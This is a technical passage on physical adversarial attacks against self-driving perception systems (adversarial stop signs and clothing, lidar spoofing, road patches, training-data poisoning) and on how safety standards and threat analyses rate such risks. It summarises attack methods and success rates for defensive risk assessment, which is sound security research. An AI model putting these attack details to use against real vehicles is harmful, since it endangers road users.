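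The probability of the failure a stress test finds is only a lower bound on the total failure probability. The lidar example by Salay and colleagues shows how weak this bound can be. They assumed a miss rate of 6.7% per frame in ordinary scenes and counted any 14 or more misses in 55 frames as a crash. One particular series with exactly 14 misses has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But there are about 4 × 10¹² such series, and together with the series that have more misses, they have the probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ that Salay and colleagues calculated. A stress test that stopped at the most likely series would underestimate the risk by a factor of several trillion.

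An attacker may need only one series of missed frames to cause a crash. If a stress test shows that five missed frames at the wrong moment are enough, the developers need to know whether an attack can produce those misses on the road, where the attacker controls an object or a signal but not individual pixels.

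## Experiments with physical attacks on perception systems

An attacker on the road cannot control the distance, angle and light in every image. A wrong output also has to get through several more steps before it hurts anyone. For an attack that hides an obstacle, the attack success probability is

P(tracker loses the obstacle) × P(vehicle does not brake) × P(no other sensor reports it) × P(no person or monitor intervenes)

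Each factor applies only to attempts that got through the previous steps. The table uses invented values for the same pattern and two different vehicles.

| Step | Camera, lidar and attentive driver | Camera only, no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker loses the obstacle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle does not brake | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No other sensor reports it | 0.2 | 1 |
| No person or monitor intervenes | 0.3 | 1 |
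| Attack success probability | 0.029 | 0.48 |

The lidar and the driver reduce the probability by a factor of almost 17, but an attacker may be able to undo part of this. An object that the lidar also misses could raise the 0.2 to nearly 1 and the result to 0.14. Drivers help only if they have time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which patches on the road surface made cars leave their lane within a driver's reaction time.

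Researchers most often report the share of single images in which a pattern fools the network, which is not one of these four factors. Suppose a pattern makes the network miss an obstacle in 90% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. If the tracker drops an obstacle after six consecutive misses, the probability that a given series of six images causes a drop is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If the tracker waits for 40 misses, the probability for a given series of 40 is 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015. But if the network either misses an obstacle for the whole approach or detects it throughout, the tracker loses 90% of obstacles with either setting.

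An attacker can also exploit the tracker. *SoK*, which covers 121 papers, describes an attack that shifts an object's apparent position in a few images, sending its track in the wrong direction. In another case, an attacker creates a false vehicle at medium distance, and the car brakes hard because its software predicts that the false vehicle will cross its path.

### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

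Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, followed attacks on stop signs through most of this chain. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They calculated how often an object detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 images per range. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly deleted detections at these rates while a tracker, planner and controller drove the simulated car.

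None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign, in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. Even the best of these attacks had almost no effect between 5 and 20 metres, where detection decides whether the car stops. At those distances, the detector YOLOv2 missed the altered sign in 33.1% of images and the unaltered sign in 32.5%. The usual measure, an average over all nine ranges, put the miss rate for the altered sign at 71%. But YOLOv2 could not detect an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either, so five of the nine ranges counted as successes whatever the pattern was.

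Wang, Luo and colleagues then adapted two of the attacks to the distances that matter for braking and to the sign's apparent size during a normal approach. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign, based on ten runs per figure.

| Detector | Speed (mph) | Published attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
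| YOLOv5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

The published attacks' success rates of zero also depended on the vehicle's settings. In further tests with YOLOv5 at 35 mph and gentle braking, the published attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With hard braking, it failed in every run with both settings. The adapted attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs with every setting.

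The simulation may also underestimate the published attacks, because random deletion treats misses as independent, whereas real misses probably last longer.

The team repeated the experiment with a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. On average, 47% of runs with the published pattern ended in a collision, as did 82% of runs with an adapted version. Averaged over three detectors, the collision rate for the published pattern rose from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The results do not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothing, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

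In all these experiments, the attackers had full access to the detector. The car had no second sensor or driver to intervene, so the results cover only the first two steps of the chain.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the security conference NDSS 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year.

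The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs. They generated patterns for each attack on two public networks, because carmakers keep their own networks secret. They drove past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, three times each.

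| Car | Sign | Combinations that worked | Car remembers a detected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring the same attacks between networks. The original results did not predict which attack would work. The attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while the one with 18.9% was among the two that succeeded.

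The last column of the table refers to a design feature that Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to fool the car only once. If the approach contains m periods in which the car could store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently, then

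- P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ
- P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five periods, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements of printed signs. Three hiding attacks fooled the networks they were designed for in 57%, 87% and 48% of images, but the estimated probability of hiding the sign for the whole approach was only 6.6%, 45% and 5.2%. For attacks transferred to six other networks, the average fell from 39% to 13%. The estimate for a transferred false stop sign was 64%. The estimates depend on the independence assumption, so the hiding attacks could do better if a pattern that works at one distance tends to work at the others.

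Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate on real cars. Car 1 resisted every attack without such a memory for stop signs, and the only car that the attacks fooled, car 2, has one. Differences between the public networks and the carmakers' own networks probably matter at least as much. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems for particular signs or to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the cars' systems to check.

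Laboratory conditions also contribute to the gap. Earlier studies often moved the camera straight towards the sign, although real signs stand beside the road. Many tests also use small objects. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of almost 80% against a network the attackers knew fully, but the signs were printed on A4 paper. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports 66% to 73% for vehicle camouflage, depending on the type of network, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model. The camouflage worked less well than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

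### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Attacks on lidar used to work only at short range and walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (also NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested them on a private road against a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. They aimed laser pulses from the roadside at a lidar on the car's roof to make a pedestrian disappear from its data. They drove four times at each of six speeds with each of two lidars. One, the Hesai AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own pulses. The table shows the results at 60 km/h.

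| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With the Livox lidar, the attack therefore hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. The Hesai result is harder to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 20 and 40 metres even without an attack.

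These percentages describe detections within each distance range, not drives that would have ended in a collision. No automated driving software controlled the car in these tests, and there were only four drives at each speed.

Sato and colleagues attacked a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when it was. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. The first test is direct evidence that a lidar attack can cause a crash, but the crash happened at a very low speed. The obstacle detection used lidar data, so the test does not show whether a camera would have prevented the collision.

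Some lidar attacks need much simpler equipment. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary mirrors created false obstacles and hid real ones. The mirrors also triggered hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware.

### Systems that drive directly from camera images

Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering commands. These end-to-end systems have no separate object tracker to filter out brief errors, but they often have other safeguards.

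Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three autonomous driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. They placed patches on the road, designed with full knowledge of each agent's neural network but no knowledge of its other software. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. For TCP, all three repetitions had the same result.

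Patches designed to steer the car off course failed at first, even though they changed the direction the network chose. TCP and NEAT both have rules that override the planned path if it differs too much from the GPS route. When Wong and colleagues switched off these rules in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

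This is good evidence that simple conventional software can stop some attacks, but it comes from only three systems on two stretches of road. The researchers turned off realistic lighting on the patches, which made the attacks easier than they would be outdoors, but they also assumed that an attacker could not change a patch once it was in place. *Beyond Crash* (2026) examines an attacker who switches patches while the car is moving and measures how closely the car follows the attacker's chosen route.

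The planners in *Off the Rails* (2026) generate several possible paths and score them to choose one. A printed patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3% and that of a third from 8.3% to 25.0%. All the test scenes came from one recorded drive. The percentages are all multiples of 1/12, which suggests that there were only 12 scenes and that the patch added two collisions for each planner. The patch never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

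### When a published attack fails

If developers test their system against every published attack and none works, the system has useful protection against someone who downloads a pattern and prints it. The result is much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts the pattern to the system, as the stop-sign experiments show.

Attacks on lidar have also become more effective after being adapted. In 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported that existing spoofing attacks, used unchanged, never created a false obstacle in the perception software of Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system. *SoK* describes adapted attacks that can create one with only a few false points. An earlier attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars that use pulse fingerprinting as a defence, but an adapted attack by Sato and colleagues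 removed 96% from one and all of them from the other.

A small mismatch can also make a dangerous attack look harmless. Wong and colleagues' stopping patch had no effect on TCP until they corrected for the way colours appear in the simulator. A test team that stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that TCP was safe.

Adaptation is harder when the attacker cannot inspect the network, and most of the successful adapted attacks relied on some inside knowledge. But an attacker can rent a car and try patterns until one works, much as Wang, Xie and colleagues did.

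### Success rates in a risk estimate

The most useful rate for a risk estimate is the share of attack attempts on the complete system, in the version that will be in service, that cause a dangerous event. None of these experiments fully meets this standard for a commercial vehicle. The tests on commercial cars come closest in the system they test, but their outcome is a missing symbol on the display, which is not in itself a dangerous event because the driver can still see the sign.

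The number of attempts limits what developers can conclude even about a single pattern. Wang, Xie and colleagues write that they cannot calculate statistical significance for individual combinations, because all three runs had the same outcome. However, the exact binomial bounds used for error-free tests also apply here. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success probability of up to 63%, and one that succeeds in all three has a success probability of at least 37%. For ten runs, the bounds are 26% and 74%. The simulated stop-sign runs are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because all ten used detection rates from the same printed sign.

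The average of 6.7% should not go into any manufacturer's risk estimate. For car 2, the attacker would choose one of the two patterns that worked every time, so the probability of hiding a stop sign is probably close to 1. For the other cars, the tests provide no reliable upper limit on this probability. An average over car models makes sense only if the attacker leaves a pattern on a public sign and does not care which cars it affects. Even then, the average has to be weighted by each model's share of traffic, and developers have to decide whether an "attempt" means the altered sign or each car that passes it.

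Developers also have to subtract failures that would have happened without the attack. If a planner collides in 16.7% of scenes without a patch and 33.3% with one, the patch adds 16.6 percentage points. Attributing the full 33.3% to the attack would count some accidental failures twice.

A successful experiment gives a lower limit for what a capable attacker can achieve against that version of the system, while a failed one gives an upper limit only for the same pattern under similar conditions. Per-image rates from laboratory networks cannot be used directly in the estimate, but they help identify weak points worth a full test.

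Developers who have no better evidence about adapted attacks can cautiously assume that the attacker always defeats the network and set the first factor in the chain to 1. They can then claim risk reduction only from safeguards that the same attack does not affect. In the example of the car with lidar and an attentive driver, this raises the attack success probability from 0.029 to 0.048, so most of the protection remains. For the driverless car with only a camera, the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.8.

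## Estimating how likely an attack is

Engineers have to multiply the frequency of attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds to get a rate of dangerous events, but no test of the vehicle can measure that frequency. Past failures are a good guide to how often a relay will fail, but past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones because attackers react to what engineers do. If a carmaker makes its cameras resistant to stickers, some attackers will give up and others may switch to lasers. A newly published method can also attract imitators. A frequency counted over the past year could therefore be far too high or far too low for the next one.

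### Recorded attacks

There are also very few recorded attacks on which to base an estimate. As of January 2026, nobody had recorded an attack aimed directly at the AI in a vehicle, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The real incidents it lists mostly concern other targets, such as charging stations and customer data on manufacturers' servers.

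The assessment's experts placed adversarial techniques and tampering during training among the top 14 of 107 risks, with "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. They considered such attacks plausible, and researchers had demonstrated adversarial techniques several times. They also warned that an attack would be hard to prove. A crash caused by a printed pattern can look like an ordinary failure to detect an obstacle, especially if the pattern is gone by the time investigators arrive. The absence of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have occurred.

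Surveys also make it hard to count attacks on machine learning itself. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four other attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to tell.

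Two of the five cases involved poisoned training data. In one of them, workers who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The other three involved manipulated inputs. In two of these, image recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

The survey gives no attack frequency, because it did not count systems or operating hours and its respondents worked in fields from healthcare to marketing. Some attacks probably also go unnoticed. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security engineers were mostly unable to detect attacks on these systems.

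Another possible reason for the low count is that the attacks are harder to carry out in practice than in the laboratory. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares research with industrial practice and finds that researchers often assume attackers have generous access, such as control over a large share of the training data or many trial queries. The records cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

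### A threat analysis step by step

Without a usable frequency, security engineers ask experts how difficult an attack would be. For road vehicles, the standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the procedure, a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe its seven steps. Here they are for an attacker who puts a printed pattern on a parked trailer so that a driverless car sees an empty road:

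1. The analysts identify what needs protection, in this case the integrity of the list of objects that the network detects.
2. They describe the threat scenario, in which someone makes a stationary vehicle disappear from that list.
3. They rate the impact on four levels, from negligible to severe. A crash at speed is severe.
4. They work out the attack paths. In one of them, the attacker develops a pattern on a public network, tries it on a rented car of the same model, and then leaves the trailer where driverless cars will pass.
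5. They rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same result, they can use the highest rating.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

One way to rate feasibility is to give points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table uses the standard's example points, with illustrative ratings for the trailer.

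| Factor | Range of points | First attacker | Imitator with a published pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to six months: 17 | A day: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
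| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built devices) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 24 | 1 |
| Feasibility | | Low | High |

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives an example scale on which severe impact has a risk value of 3 when feasibility is low and 5, the maximum, when feasibility is high.

The first attacker's rating depends almost entirely on the time estimate. If the work took one month instead of six, the points for time would fall from 17 to 4 and the total to 11. Feasibility would rise from low to high, skipping medium.

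The standard also allows analysts to rate feasibility solely by how the attacker reaches the target. Attacks over a network are rated high, and those that need physical access are rated very low. Breier and Hou object that an open maintenance port then gets the same rating as a well-protected chip. An analyst who classed the trailer's pattern as a physical attack would have to rate its feasibility very low, even after anyone could download and print the pattern.

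### Why ratings age

Breier and Hou calculate how publishing an attack on vehicle hardware changes its feasibility. In this attack, an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip a check of its own software. The first attacker may need months to find the right position and timing for the pulse, which gives 27 points and very low feasibility. Someone who follows a published procedure needs at most a week, which reduces the total to 11 points and raises the feasibility to high for the same chip.

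One recommendation is to rate every attack as if the attacker were reproducing a known method, unless there is evidence that the preparatory work must be repeated for each new target. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so a method has plenty of time to become known. Another recommendation is to give no credit for untested resistance. Both rules make sense for perception networks, since one pattern can work on every car with the same network. A carmaker can retrain the network to force attackers to find a new pattern, but it would need tests to show that finding one had become any harder.

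Tools for some attacks are already cheap. Breier and Hou put the price of equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage at tens of dollars, and that of an electromagnetic pulse generator at a few hundred. In *RMF* (2024), Schröder and Breier used an existing software package and an ordinary graphics card to poison a traffic sign classifier in about 17 minutes, including training. These figures do not show how quickly attacks are becoming easier, so a carmaker cannot use them to determine how long a rating will remain valid. It is safer to review a rating whenever someone publishes a relevant attack or tool.

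### Hazard analysis and threat analysis together

Conventional hazard analysis for cars assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the car industry's counterpart to a SIL, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the situation, and whether the driver could still control it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines this analysis with a TARA and applies both to five limitations of networks that interpret camera images. The table gives the TARA ratings.

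| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Poor generalisation | A change in the input data leads to missed objects | Medium | High |
| Low efficiency | Rapidly changing scenes slow down perception | Medium | Medium |
| Low efficiency | Late outputs affect the planned path | Low | Low |
| Poor explainability | Manipulated inputs cause errors that are hard to trace | Medium | Medium |
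| Poor plausibility | An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong decision | Low | Medium |
| Poor robustness | A crafted object disturbs the sensor data | Medium | High |
| Poor robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | High |
| Poor robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | High |

Combining the hazard analysis with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is useful because they can rate the same weakness differently. Implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, are a fairly small concern in the hazard analysis, partly because a driver may be able to correct the car. They matter more in the TARA because an attacker can try to provoke them. For adversarial inputs, the hazard analysis assumes that a fully automated car has no driver to take over.

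Some of the reasons behind the ratings are less convincing. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of both generalisation threats as medium because the inputs are rare. Rarity makes accidental failures less frequent, but it does not hinder an attacker who can put the unusual object on the road. They rate the sticker as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, whereas the points method rates it low or high, depending on whether someone has already published a pattern.

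Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of other experts, and acknowledge that they are subjective. Their results help to decide which weaknesses to investigate first, but a "high" risk in the table does not correspond to any rate of dangerous events.

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) covers a wider range of attacks. It reviews more than 170 papers and introduces qualitative measures of how exposed a vehicle is to each attack and how severe the consequences would be. It concludes that the field needs more realistic evaluations and more research on attacks during training and on complete systems. Like a feasibility rating, the exposure measure does not show how likely an attack is, because a vehicle can be exposed to an attack that nobody attempts.

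### Measuring the attacker's effort

Schröder and Breier tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They poisoned half of the training images for a network that recognises German traffic signs, so that the network would learn to give a wrong answer when a hidden trigger appeared. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They then reported four values:

- the damage, a combination of accuracy and three related measures, at 4.62
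- the number of steps the attacker had to complete, at 21
- the time, at 1,037 seconds
- the computing resources, at 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory

No single value can represent the attacker's effort, because seconds, gigabytes and steps have no common unit. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) avoids this problem by assigning points by convention. Up to six months of work counts for 17 points and an expert's skill for 6, but no measurement shows that the time should count almost three times as much as the skill.

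The damage figure is doubtful. Schröder and Breier say they subtracted each of the four measures from 1 and added the results, but their published values give 3.89, and such a sum cannot exceed 4. The 6% accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because if it applied to ordinary images, the first routine test would expose the attack. A backdoor is dangerous when the network works normally until the trigger appears.

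Their measurements also leave out the work of getting control of half the training data, which is probably the hardest part of the attack. Seventeen minutes of computing is very little effort for an employee who manages the data, but an outsider might never gain the access needed to start. A more useful measure would include the effort needed to gain access, which depends on the developer's organisation as much as on the network.

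### Poisoned data, deceived sensors and altered weights

Altering the weights is the easiest of these attacks to limit, because the developer knows exactly what the weights should be. Each time the vehicle starts, it can compare a digital fingerprint of the stored network with the original and prevent driving if they differ. This check detects a replaced file or a change made after the developer took the fingerprint, but not changes a supplier made beforehand or changes an attacker makes in memory while the vehicle is running.

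Schröder and Breier describe Rowhammer, an attack on running memory that flips individual bits where the weights are stored. Breier and Hou note that researchers have mostly demonstrated such effects on hardware other than car controllers. They also warn against relying on protection designed for accidental faults, because researchers have successfully attacked processors certified to ASIL D, the highest automotive safety level. Engineers can test the remaining attacks on the actual hardware, so they have a firmer basis for rating them than for rating an unknown printed pattern.

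Physics limits attacks that deceive a sensor. A laser needs a line of sight to its target, and engineers can measure the distances and vehicle speeds at which a given device works. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate that one laser set-up costs about $10,000 and is hard to carry and easy to see. But the attacker need not always be at the roadside. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers embedded a false road sign in a digital billboard advertisement, and a car on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Someone who broke into a billboard network could try this in many places at once.

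Data poisoning is limited by who can change the training set. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents most often dismissed this attack because outsiders had no access to the data. That is reasonable for a company that records and labels its own images, but the case of the sabotaged labels shows that insiders can also be a threat. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as highly feasible because they assume that an attacker can upload images to the training set.

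An hourly attack frequency also does not suit poisoning, because the attacker acts once, before delivery, and every vehicle that receives the network then has the same weakness. Developers would have to estimate the probability that a given training set contains a working trigger, and then how often someone would use it. The NIS Cooperation Group considers it highly complex to assess the risk of a hostile state interfering with training.

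Adversarial objects on the road are the hardest to limit. Eleven respondents in the survey dismissed manipulated inputs because attackers could not reach their networks' input data, but anyone can put an object in front of a road vehicle's camera. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software and possibly no equipment beyond a printer. The developer also has no complete list of the patterns that might work.

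### Whether raters agree

A rating is more useful if another expert would give the same one. Breier and Hou cite complaints from the car industry that the points method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. They don't report how often two analysts agree, so the size of the problem is unclear, though the different ratings for a sticker suggest that it is not small.

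As a check, the survey by Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Respondents as a group rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The average of many ratings therefore contained some information, but a single person's rating could be badly wrong.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Respondents who said they knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. They may understand the danger better, or they may overestimate the danger of the attacks they have studied. Without a record of real attacks, nobody can check which group is right. A carmaker that asks several analysts to rate the same attack separately can at least see how far their answers differ.

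### Turning words into numbers

A risk budget needs numbers, and one way to get them is to assign a value to each verbal rating. Chakraborty and Chen do this for eight types of physical attack, drawn from 56 papers. They rate how easy each attack is to carry out, how well the attacker can hide it, and how cheap it is. On each scale, the level most favourable to the attacker gets 1, the middle level 2/3 and the least favourable 1/3. They multiply the three values and treat the product as the likelihood that someone will use the attack.

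| Attack | Ease | Concealment | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of a real object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch with an adversarial pattern | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected image, laser or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

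Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that the values are subjective but say they accurately reflect the true order of likelihood. Part of that order depends on the numbers they chose. If the middle level were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall below the 3D object. The ratios between scores are even less reliable. A printed picture scores 27 times as high as a laser, but if the lowest level were worth 1/10 instead of 1/3, the ratio would be 1,000.

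The scores are not probabilities either. A score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use a printed picture, but the place and time period would be undefined. Multiplying the factors is also wrong. If each of three favourable features on its own made an attack 67% likely, the formula would give a likelihood of only 30% when all three were present.

Some comparisons hold whatever numbers the analysts choose. The printed picture is easier, better hidden and cheaper than the laser, so it ranks as more likely under any scale that keeps the levels in order. Breier and Hou use the same principle to compare attack paths. One path dominates another if it causes at least the same damage and is no harder in any of the five factors. Neither camouflage nor the 3D object dominates the other, since one is cheaper and the other is easier to use and hide, so the verbal levels alone don't determine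 which is more likely.

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, handle the numbers more carefully. They test a network separately under each kind of disturbance, such as rain, sensor noise or an adversarial attack, and estimate the average damage ρᵢ for each. They then weight each result by its likelihood αᵢ:

risk = Σᵢ αᵢ × ρᵢ

The likelihoods add up to 1. Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers, and they store the test results so that analysts can change the likelihoods without running the network again. In their example of a car in a city, they assume a 0.1% chance of an adversarial change to a street sign. If the network failed on 80% of such signs, attacks would add 8 × 10⁻⁴ to the error rate. The formula is sound, but its result depends on the assumed chance. If the true chance were 1%, attacks would add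 ten times as much.

A feasibility rating cannot supply that figure because it describes how hard an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out. Even a direct rating of likelihood leaves a wide range. Suppose 1,000 cars in a city each drive 5,000 hours a year. One analyst might use "medium" to mean one attack a year on the whole fleet, and another might mean one a week. These readings give 2 × 10⁻⁷ and about 10⁻⁵ attacks per driving hour, respectively. If every attack succeeded, the first rate would be inside the SIL 2 band and the second just outside the SIL 1 band.

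## What safety standards and laws require

Several standards and laws set a maximum permitted rate for accidental failures. For attacks, standards and laws usually require a process or a judgement instead, and some do not cover attacks at all. A maximum permitted rate for successful attacks could save analysts from arguing over what "medium" means.

### Numerical targets

| Document | Permitted rate | What the rate covers |
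|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | From 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4 | Dangerous random hardware failures of a safety function |
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C, 10⁻⁸ at ASIL D | Random hardware failures |
| Certification rules for large aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Failures with catastrophic effects |
| EU regulation on railway risk assessment | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if many people could die, 10⁻⁷ if very few are at risk | Failures of a technical function |
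| EU regulation on automated driving (2022) | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as a suggestion | The whole driving system |

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply their numerical failure-rate targets only to random hardware failures. A car could meet the ASIL D target even if its neural network missed one pedestrian in ten, because the hardware calculation does not include those misses.

The railway figures apply to the failure of a function, so in principle they include the network's errors. They are hard to reconcile with the safe.trAIn project's target for its driverless train, a 1% probability of failure per demand. If an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours, this target allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous events per hour, 100 times the weaker railway figure. The project could still defend its target by comparing the train with a human driver.

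The figure for automated driving comes closest to a limit on total risk, because it includes deaths caused by any component. However, it is only an example, and manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. It also comes from accident statistics, which provide little evidence about attacks on perception.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508 and its companions

IEC 61508 does not ban neural networks above SIL 1, although engineers sometimes read it that way. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software techniques, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and a recommendation against it at SIL 2 to 4. This entry covers software that predicts and corrects faults during operation, not a network that looks for people on a track. Developers may also use a technique that the standard recommends against if they justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor.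 The main obstacle for a perception network is that much of the standard's software process depends on a specification that nobody can write.

The same edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. If they find such an action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis. The standard therefore relies on security specialists to analyse the threat but gives no method for including their findings in the failure rate.

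ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, addresses AI more directly. It classifies AI technology by whether developers can show that it complies with existing functional safety standards. For technology that does not comply directly, it describes a three-stage approach with acceptance criteria for each stage. It also has a section on adversarial and other malicious inputs, and an annex on how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. Because it is a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a train against it.

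A successor in three parts, the TS 22440 series, is meant to change this. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together:

- Part 1 contains requirements, which ISO/IEC intends developers to use together with the functional safety standards for their field.
- Part 2 gives guidance on the same topics, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body.
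- Part 3 gives examples of application. Its scope, as BSI describes it, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

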